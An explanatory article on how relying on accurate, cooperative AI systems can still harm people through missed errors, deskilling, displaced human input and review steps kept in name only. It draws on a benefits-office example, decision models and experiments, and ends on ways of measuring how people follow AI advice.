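# Harm from relying on well-behaved AI: how it arises and how it is studied

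## What reliance is, and how a well-behaved model can do harm

Reliance on AI means letting an AI system's output determine what one concludes, writes or does. Psychologists, computer scientists and safety researchers study it because it can leave people worse off even when the system works much as its makers intended. A well-behaved model produces outputs that are fluent, cooperative, inoffensive and mostly correct. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often fit that description.

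Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office signs forty decision letters a day. An LLM drafts each letter from the claimant's file, and she checks the draft before signing it. Ninety-nine drafts in a hundred are correct. In the first weeks she opens the file beside each draft, looks up the income threshold and recalculates the award. Because the drafts keep turning out to be correct, she gradually checks less. After a year she only glances at the opening paragraph before signing.

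On these figures, two of the week's two hundred drafts are wrong, and she now signs both. A claimant who loses rent money because of one of them is harmed by false content, and the obvious remedy is a more accurate model. But a more accurate model would not undo the other changes in the office. The caseworker can no longer work out a complicated award from the rules alone. Her letters no longer include things claimants told her on the phone. Her manager still assures the public that a person decides every case. These are harms through reliance, and they would exist even in a week when every letter was correct.

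### Terms

Reliance is something a person does. The caseworker relies on the draft when she signs it, whatever she thinks of it. Trust is an attitude, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. A person can easily have one without the other. A caseworker with a backlog may sign drafts she distrusts, and a colleague who thinks the model is excellent may write every letter by hand because he likes the work. A staff survey about trust in AI therefore doesn't measure reliance.

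Overreliance is relying on an AI output when checking it or doing the work oneself would have been better. The common definition that Ibrahim and colleagues report covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Their example of the first is a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole despite knowing enough to spot it. The second matters more for a well-behaved model and is harder to identify, because there is no wrong answer to point to.

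Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. In the benefits office, that means signing the 198 correct drafts each week and rewriting the two wrong ones. A caseworker who does this accepts 99 per cent of drafts, and one who signs everything accepts 100 per cent, so a manager can learn very little about reliance from the acceptance rate alone.

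Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it missed, instead of looking for oneself. Complacency is slack monitoring of a system that has so far worked well. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by how the system first fails after a run of correct operation. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reflects complacency. If the draft applies last year's income threshold and the caseworker signs it, that is automation bias. If the system normally flags claimants who may qualify for a disability supplement, and she doesn't notice when it fails to flag one, that is complacency. Other researchers count both mistakes as automation bias.

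Cognitive offloading is handing part of a task to a tool while still directing and judging the result, as when a student decides which sum to do and does it on a calculator. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish this from what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, as when a student pastes in the whole problem and copies out the solution. Participants in their experiments became more accurate when an AI assistant was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave consider surrender something new that needs its own theory of reasoning.

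Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Before You Think*. They see surrender as ordinary deference, like that of patients who accept a diagnosis they could not have reached themselves. They predict that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce the same pattern, though this is untested so far. They may well be right about the theory, but that matters less for the benefits office. A patient defers to a doctor whose training and licence others have checked, whereas the caseworker's job is to check the AI's answers.

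Human oversight is a person's ability to notice, question and stop or change what an AI system produces. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, these overseers' job is to detect errors, discriminatory outcomes and other outputs that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which concerns AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), breaks effective oversight into adequate knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention when it fails. The caseworker has oversight if she can see the file, knows where the drafts tend to go wrong, and is allowed to hold a letter back before it reaches the claimant.

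### Four routes to harm

Reliance on a well-behaved model leads to harm by four routes, and only one of them, the missed fault, needs a wrong answer.

A missed fault is a rare error that gets through because checking has lapsed. The office may still make fewer mistakes than before. Suppose the caseworker got three letters in a hundred wrong working alone, and gets one in a hundred wrong with the model. Her own errors fell more or less at random, but the model's may repeatedly affect the same people, such as those whose income changes from month to month. An office that tracks only its overall error rate would see the improvement and miss this pattern. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, by researchers who test how people and AI perform together, makes the general point that average gains can mask rare but severe failures.

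People can lose a skill even when the tool they rely on is always right. Habitual users of satellite navigation become disoriented when the application is unavailable and are worse at finding their own way, according to a 2020 study cited by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues. Deskilling is a lasting decline in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the tool.

Whether such a loss matters is open to argument, since few people regret losing mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that calculators are highly reliable, that the skill they replace is narrow, and that errors usually do little harm, whereas LLMs are not yet reliably correct and affect reasoning, writing and judgement at once. The point about reliability weakens as models improve, but the point about breadth doesn't, and it already has some support in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*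 (2026) documents a decline in retained mathematical knowledge with generative AI, and contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which brought large gains in efficiency without such a decline. The paper attributes the difference to surrender, though it infers this from which students lost ground and under what supervision.

A model's words and judgements can also replace human input, which is the judgement, meaning, style or information that a person contributes to a piece of work. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people who used AI-generated email suggestions increasingly struggled to tell the suggested language from their own intended phrasing. In the benefits office, a correct and courteous draft may leave out something the caseworker knew that wasn't in the file, such as that the claimant's daughter handles her post. Harm by this route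 is the easiest to overstate, because a claimant may well prefer the model's clearer prose, and nobody loses anything when the caseworker had nothing to add.

Finally, a review step can survive in name only. The caseworker still signs every letter but no longer judges the case. Even if the decision is correct, the claimant has not had the human decision the office promised, and the office believes it has a safeguard that it doesn't. When a fault does occur, the caseworker who signed takes the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its automated system failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The Harvard law journal site JOLT Digest describes the driver as a "liability sponge", a person who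 absorbs responsibility for a failure of design. It attributes the distraction to people's tendency to disengage when their only task is to watch a largely reliable system, and adds that the same arrangement is pervasive in administrative decision-making.

### From automation to chatbots

The study of reliance is much older than chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automated systems and grouped the problems into three kinds. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause of it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without properly considering the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can lead to misuse. The manager who reduced the caseworker's job to signing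 letters, and set a quota of forty a day, is partly responsible for her overreliance.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey judged that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention, so carelessness is a poor description of what happened to the caseworker. The evidence comes from alarms and decision aids with fairly definite outputs, so it applies to fluent prose only by analogy.

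OpenAI brought the term into its safety documentation for chatbots in March 2023, in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on risks that accompanied the model. The report describes overreliance as excessive trust in and dependence on the model, leading to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight, a definition that combines an attitude with a behaviour. Two of its observations have held up. OpenAI expected overreliance to grow with a model's capability and reach, because mistakes become harder for the average user to detect while general trust rises. It also reported early studies suggesting that the model's hedging, one of OpenAI's own mitigations, might increase overreliance because users came to trust its cautious manner. The section also mentions that dependence may hinder people from learning new skills or cause them to lose old ones, but it focuses mainly on unnoticed errors.

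### Current framings

Ibrahim and colleagues want the measurement of overreliance to become central to LLM research. They consider the objection that the problem will go away as models improve. Following OpenAI, they reply that better models make errors harder to see, and that legal and social reasons for human oversight will remain. This reply holds as long as some errors remain. A simpler reply is that some harms don't depend on errors, such as deskilling and the flattening of culture, which Ibrahim and colleagues count among the long-term risks.

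They admit that their evidence on how common overreliance is is weaker. They had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted a report as overreliance only if all three agreed. The yearly number rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. But people file incident reports when something has visibly gone wrong, so the count includes only cases where someone missed a fault, and leaves out harms such as a caseworker forgetting how to calculate an award.

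In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, the philosopher Slater names three harms that would remain even if developers succeeded in stopping chatbots from inventing falsehoods. The first is harmful content made of true statements, such as an accurate account of crimes by immigrants that leaves out everyone else's. This harm lies in the content, and a reader who checked every figure would find no errors.

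His second worry is uniformity. He cites a study in which people who used ChatGPT to solve problems had more creative ideas on average, but the ideas were less varied as a group. He adds that in his own field, chatbots repeat the common view that John Stuart Mill thought everyone should always do whatever has the best consequences, although Mill wrote that some good acts are not obligatory. A researcher who takes the common view as settled never looks at the alternatives, which would be a loss even if the common view were correct. Of Slater's three harms, uniformity is closest to the displacement of human input, but across a whole field.

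The third is that a chatbot may confirm mistaken beliefs people already hold. Slater's example is a chatbot denying that anyone in *Star Trek* ever says "Beam us up, Scotty", which does occur in the animated series. The answer is wrong even if the model did not invent the mistake, so this case belongs with the missed fault.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, shift the focus from the user to the institution. They are concerned with plausible failures that are spread across people and components, build up slowly, and weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. The caseworker's year closely fits what they call calibration debt, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent checks would justify. She relies on the system more after every uneventful week, though its drafts for unusual claimants are no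 better than at the start, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce her reliance. Kasneci and Kasneci call the empty review step "fictional human oversight", meaning that the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement.

Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a way of organising existing research and do not estimate how common such failures are. They also warn against reading too much into approval records. If an office sends out nearly every draft unchanged, the model may be excellent or the review may be a formality, and nobody can tell which from the record alone.

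## Deciding when reduced checking is a harm

The caseworker who stopped opening files had a good reason. Recalculating an award takes perhaps ten minutes, which for forty letters is most of a working day, and the draft is nearly always right. Nobody would object if she stopped checking her calculator's arithmetic. So checking less isn't a harm in itself, and deciding when it becomes one requires some idea of why it happens and who is worse off because of it.

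### A model of someone who checks

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, models the caseworker's reasoning mathematically in a hiring setting. A recruiter must accept or reject a candidate who is either good or bad, and she wants only to be right. A machine gives her a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for bad ones. The machine's precision, a, sets how strong that tendency is. The probability density of the score is a × s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a × (1−s)^(a−1) for a bad one. At a = 1 both densities are flat, so the score carries no information. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

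Once she has seen the score, the recruiter uses Bayes' rule to work out the posterior probability P that the candidate is good, meaning her probability in the light of the score. If good and bad candidates are equally common to begin with,

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)).

She can now act on the score or check and find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and the effort of checking subtracts C, which is between 0 and 1/2. If she acts on the score, she picks the likelier option, so her expected value is the larger of P and 1 − P. If she checks, she gets 1 − C for certain. She therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

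If C = 0.2, she checks whenever she is less than 80 per cent sure. With a useless machine (a = 1), P is always one half, so she checks everybody. At a = 2, P = s, so she checks candidates who score between 0.2 and 0.8. The scores of the whole pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at that precision, so she checks 60 per cent of candidates. Among the other 40 per cent, her chance of a mistake ranges from 0 to 20 per cent and averages 10 per cent, so she gets 4 per cent of all her decisions wrong. At a = 5, she checks only candidates who score between about 0.41 and 0.59.

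| Precision a | Errors if she always followed the score | Share she checks | Errors she makes | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 3% | about 6% | about 1.2% | 0.98 |

Her payoff is her accuracy minus the cost of her effort, and it rises all the way down the table. Her accuracy does not. It is perfect with the useless machine, reaches its lowest point when a is a little above 2, and recovers as the machine approaches perfection. This is Dell'Acqua's central result, that a more precise AI can lead to less accurate decisions. Bias plays no part in it. The recruiter knows exactly how good the machine is and does what is best for her. (A real user may not know, and fluent output can make a model seem more reliable than it is.)

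The zero in the top row depends on the strong assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua made it to keep the mathematics simple, and he notes that without it accuracy would trace a J instead of a U as the machine improves. If a recruiter who checks is right only nine times in ten, her error rate is 10 per cent at a = 1, 13 per cent at a = 2 and about 2 per cent at a = 5. A mediocre machine still makes her less accurate than she was alone, but a good one makes her much more accurate. His other theorem, that recruiters who underrate the machine decide more accurately because they check more, depends on the same assumption. If the machine is more reliable than the check, distrusting it can make decisions worse.

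### When someone else pays for the errors

In this model, only the recruiter loses anything when she is wrong. In the benefits office, however, a caseworker who signs a wrong letter may never hear about it, while the claimant misses the rent. Suppose that with each error an outsider also loses an amount L, and let L = 1, the same as the recruiter loses. Moving from the useless machine to one with a = 2 raises the recruiter's payoff by 0.04 but also increases outsiders' losses by 0.04, which cancels the gain.

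A recruiter who counted the outsiders' losses as her own would check whenever P lay between 0.1 and 0.9. At a = 2 that means checking 80 per cent of candidates instead of 60, and her errors would fall from 4 per cent to 1. Her own payoff would drop by 0.01, and outsiders would save 0.03. So half of the 40 per cent of candidates she doesn't check weren't worth checking even when outsiders' losses are counted. Reduced checking does harm in the other half, where a check would have been worthwhile but the benefit would have gone to outsiders. A good enough machine reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At a = 5, L would have to exceed about 14 before the outsiders' losses cancelled her gain from using it instead of the useless machine. That is a large loss for a misjudged job application, but perhaps not for a wrongly stopped benefit payment.

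In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give the worker and the institution separate stakes and drop the assumption of perfect effort. Their worker decides how much to delegate to an AI and how hard to verify its output. Verification catches an error only with some probability, and a worker who catches one redoes the task herself and may fail. In their example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12.

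On Huang and colleagues' numbers, suppose a worker can't spot the AI's mistakes and her effort cost for doing the task by hand is 2. Her expected payoff is 2.5 if she does the task herself and 3.1 if she hands it over, so she hands it over. The payoff to her institution, which bears 30 per cent of her effort cost, then falls from 6.9 to 4.9. Having the AI available can leave her employer worse off but not her, because she can always ignore it. Huang and colleagues also found that the worker's best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can switch her from one to the other, and a manager might see careful work one month and none the next.

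Paying people for accuracy is the obvious remedy, but it works less well as the AI improves. If the AI errs once in a hundred tasks, flawless checking raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so a bonus for accuracy hardly rewards checking. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate p goes to zero. In a simple version, a worker who puts in effort e catches a fraction e of the AI's errors at a cost of e²/2. If she earns R for each correct answer, she chooses e = R × p. Getting her to catch half the errors takes R = 50 when the AI errs once in a hundred tasks, and R = 500 when it errs once in a thousand. More elaborate schemes have the same problem if they reward only observed accuracy. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the tasks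 and paying people for catching those.

The problem of increasingly expensive vigilance comes from earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A rational manager facing these costs may hold back a better tool, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged.

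All of this is theory, though people do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments on overreliance in which participants engaged more when verifying took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake became more noticeable.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, hired at their usual rates through a freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested its respondents' mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

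Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to one of four conditions: no AI, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, or one that was practically always right. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They first did four résumés without AI and eight with it, getting feedback on each, and only the remaining 32 counted. After he dropped 19 people who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained. The figures below are his estimates after adjusting for recruiters' characteristics.

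| Condition | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The experiment provides only thin evidence that better AI makes people perform worse, though people often cite it as proof. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85 per cent AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (p about 0.5). Dell'Acqua's stronger result uses a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, the 75 per cent group scored about 7.4 and the 85 per cent group about 7.2, with p between 0.05 and 0.06. In the paper, recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than those with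 no AI, although Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they did worse.

The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite match the model's prediction. People with no useful machine should check the most, yet recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on a résumé, about as long as those with the 85 per cent AI. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent ten seconds more than any other group. It would be as fair to say that the weaker AI made recruiters spend more time as that the stronger one made them spend less. Clicks, the other measure of effort, didn't differ reliably between the groups.

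Experience also seemed to matter. Among recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience, the 75 per cent AI raised accuracy by about 3 points and the near-perfect AI by 11. Among the less experienced, the gains were 0.4 and 17. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking for themselves, which helps when the AI is weak and hurts when it is nearly perfect. This is plausible, but the less experienced group had only 49 people, about a dozen per condition.

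Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results: the recruiters relied on the AI too little. Those with the 85 per cent AI would have scored 85 per cent if they had approved everything it recommended, but their interventions lowered the score to 74. He also doubts that the difference between the weak and strong AI would replicate. The instructions said that one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well", and that the designers were "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other, so the praise may have had more effect than the percentages. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

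Neither reading supports deliberately giving people a worse AI. HBS AI Institute's 2026 retrospective *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* treats the lesson as one about interaction design, for instance prompting people to form a view before they see the recommendation.

### Judging a particular case

Whether reduced checking is harmful in a given office, school or household depends on four things: what it is compared with, who bears the errors, whether all users of the model share them, and whether the skill or the person's own voice matters in itself.

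Judging harm starts with choosing a comparison, because the choice can reverse the verdict. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from around mid-2026, argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done otherwise. One of his examples is a set of experiments on loneliness. Fifteen minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore helps compared with YouTube but makes little difference compared with the stranger. The experiments did not test spending time with friends.

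The pattern is similar for information. People who explored questions about crime and vaccines with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and with about the same beliefs as people who searched the web. Results were mixed when the chatbot was compared with text by expert bodies such as the World Health Organization, and it sometimes did worse. Most of those studies used models that are now old, so the direction of the results may have changed, as Tappin says.

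Whether signing drafts unread counts as a harm in the benefits office depends on the comparison, so an evaluator who reports only one has largely decided the answer by choosing it. Signing unread is an improvement on the caseworker writing letters alone, when three in a hundred are wrong. Compared with her reading every draft properly, it is a loss only if the office could really spare the time. If the office instead sent the AI's drafts out without her signature, claimants would get the same letters and the office would save a salary.

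Whichever comparison is right, it also matters who bears the errors. If a man lets a chatbot plan his holiday and never checks the train times, he is the one who misses the train when they are wrong. He may be unwise, but the trade between effort and risk is his to make. The caseworker makes that trade for the claimant, without the claimant's knowledge. It also matters whether the people who bear the errors can notice and correct them. A claimant who understands the rules can appeal, but one who trusts the office will go without what they are owed.

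Errors shared by everyone who uses the same model do more harm than the error rate suggests, because a second opinion may repeat them. Suppose a claimant asks a second office to look at her case again. If caseworkers each get three letters in a hundred wrong, independently of one another, both will be wrong 9 times in 10,000. If both offices instead sign drafts from the same model, which gets one letter in a hundred wrong and makes the same mistake each time, both will be wrong 100 times in 10,000. The model makes a third as many errors as a caseworker, but the claimant is about eleven times as likely to get a wrong answer from both offices. Real caseworkers also share some mistakes because they had the same training, so the true gap will be smaller. An evaluator can estimate it by having two people and two runs of the model handle the same cases, then comparing how often each pair gets the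 same cases wrong.

Finally, the skill or the voice may matter apart from the result. A skill can matter because the person will need it when the tool is missing or wrong. Whether the skill declines and how often the need will arise are factual questions that only a test of unaided performance can answer. A person can also simply want to be able to do the thing, as people who could buy bread still like to know how to bake it. Hardly anyone minds who worded an appeal against a parking fine, but a condolence letter is worth something because the sender chose the words, and a perfect one from a model may be worth less than a clumsy one.

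Skill also has to be considered separately, because the model of the recruiter covers only one decision at a time. Any single check does almost nothing to maintain a caseworker's ability, so she never has reason to make that check for the sake of her skill. But after a year of skipping checks, she may not be able to check at all.

### The case for deference

A fair comparison often favours the AI. Critics of unchecked reliance tend to compare it with a careful, unhurried expert, but most users never had access to one. Most people who accept a chatbot's answer without checking would have done the same with a search result, a friend's opinion or their own first guess. Tappin makes this point about chatbots generally, without claiming that people should defer to them, but it applies especially to reduced checking.

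*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On average, using only the better of the two would have improved the measured performance.

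When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the three tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues use as examples, all from one research team, show the contrast. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

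Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, but newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search and screen the literature on generative AI and extract its results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. The effect size of that loss was 0.35, or 0.20 without outlying experiments.

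In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked participants to classify statements as true or false, with or without seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Seeing the estimate cut effort by 9 to 11 per cent on three measures, including time. Dell'Acqua's model predicts this effect. But the reduced effort did little damage to the quality of people's own judgement, and accuracy rose from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent.

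Participants did worse than they could have because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. They would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues got the best result, 74.9 per cent, by letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest along with its assessment. Showing people the assessment added almost nothing, since the figure without it was 74.7 per cent.

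People have less to add as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used the participants' earlier behaviour to predict how they would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The estimates were that the model alone would get 86.4 per cent right, people making every decision with its help 83.0 per cent, and the best division of labour 86.7 per cent. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

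On a task like this one, a person who stops checking a strong model is probably doing the right thing, and a manager who insists on careful review is spending staff time to get less accurate results. Reduced checking doesn't lead to more mistakes on average in such cases, so anyone who calls it a harm has to say what else is wrong with it.

### What deference leaves out

That conclusion holds for the outcomes the experiments measured, which were mostly accuracy, quality or speed over a single session. Vaccaro and colleagues say in the 2026 review that their estimates don't establish what happens to learning or skill retention. The pooled averages cover very different tasks, and fewer than a tenth of the 2026 comparisons included the AI alone. The benchmark is also biased slightly upward, because it uses the higher of the person's and the AI's scores, and when the two are about equally good,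 chance decides which is higher.

A more serious limit is that laboratory tasks give the person and the AI much the same information, and workplaces often don't. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that decisions often involve considerations that are hard to digitise, or unusual circumstances where prior knowledge helps. A caseworker may know that a claimant's daughter handles her post, for example, and even a better model couldn't get that from the file. The finding that combinations do well when the person is stronger applies here, because the caseworker is stronger on letters where she has such knowledge, even if the model beats her on the other ninety-odd per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution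 that this is only an association.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In that case, the fair comparison is between people working with AI and people working unaided, and the combination usually does better. Where full automation is permissible, the evidence for deferring to the AI doesn't support the practice in many offices of having a caseworker sign letters she hasn't read. If she adds nothing to a draft, the evidence supports sending it without her signature and telling claimants so. Keeping her to sign unread letters adds a salary without improving the letters.

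Someone also has to establish that the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues could do this because their statements came with answers, which they used to turn GPT-4o's raw scores into probabilities that matched how often it was right. The benefits office has no such answers. It can learn how good the drafts are only by having someone work out a sample of awards independently, and it has to keep doing so because the rules and the claimants change. If everyone defers to the AI, the office won't have the evidence to tell whether deferring is still justified.

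## Measuring how people follow AI answers in an experiment

Nobody in the benefits office knows which of the AI's drafts are wrong, so nobody can tell whether the caseworker is right to defer to them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers she knows, deciding which ones the AI will get wrong, and recording what people do with its advice.

### The standard design

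A participant first answers a question alone. The AI then gives advice, which the experimenter has secretly arranged to be right on some questions and wrong on others. The participant keeps or changes her answer, then rates her confidence in the final one, for instance from 0 to 100. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this design to research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor framework.

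The first answer shows what the participant would have done without the AI. The experiment assigns wrong advice to questions at random, so those questions are no harder on average than the rest, and a difference in the final answers must come from the advice. The confidence rating shows whether people sense that they were misled.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. This has two drawbacks. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, and few people write down their own answer before they open a chatbot at work. Experimenters can instead skip the first answer and compare participants who have the AI with a separate group who don't, or take the AI away on one randomly chosen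 question. These designs are closer to ordinary use, but they show only how well people do alone on average, not what a given person would have answered to a given question.

### The measures

The follow rate is the share of AI recommendations a person accepts, and the override rate is the share she doesn't. Both are useful only when the experimenter calculates them separately for right and wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, a figure that combines right and wrong advice.

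When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

If the caseworker works out an award of £300, the draft has £400 and she settles on £380, the weight is 80/100, or 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix.) The measure doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, and it is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, which happens often if the person and the model are both usually right.

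Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the person corrected by following right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice).

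Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always relied appropriately would score 1 on each. Suppose the caseworker goes through 100 old cases, and an experimenter has altered half the drafts to make them wrong. Working alone, she gets 60 cases right. In the 50 cases with correct drafts, her first answer is wrong in 20, and she switches to the draft in 15 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In the 50 cases with wrong drafts, her first answer is right in 30, and she sticks to it in 12 of those, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4.

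Her follow rates would give a different impression. If she accepts every draft that agrees with her, she follows 45 of the 50 right drafts and, assuming her own mistakes match the model's, 38 of the 50 wrong ones. But the model misled her in only 18 of those 38 cases, and she would have made the same mistake by herself in the other 20. Schemmer and colleagues designed their measures to separate these two kinds of case, so the measures require the person's own first answer.

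Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, offers another pair. Let H be the share of right advice a person follows and F the share of wrong advice she follows. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and it is 0 for someone who follows both equally often. Bias is the general leaning, and a negative value means that she tends to follow. The caseworker, with H = 0.90 and F = 0.76, has a sensitivity of 0.58 and a bias of −0.99. If a share is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies to people's guesses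 about which of their teammates are AI, adds half to the count and one to the total.

Sensitivity and threshold need separate measures because people with opposite habits can score equally well. Suppose one person follows 90 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice, while another follows 50 per cent of right advice and 10 per cent of wrong advice. Both have a sensitivity of 1.28, and when half the advice is right, both respond appropriately 70 per cent of the time. If the AI improves until 99 per cent of its advice is right, the first person responds appropriately 90 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that equal accuracy can hide a shifted threshold, and adds that expertise doesn't protect people from the shift.

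The same problem of interpretation arises in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on explanations. Participants relied more appropriately overall when the AI explained its advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they were no better at catching mistakes. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

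### Shaw and Nave's theory and first study

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In their account, people who offload use System 3 to help them deliberate, while people who surrender skip deliberation. They accept that surrender may be sensible when the AI is better than the person. They predict that the accuracy of people who surrender will rise and fall with the AI's.

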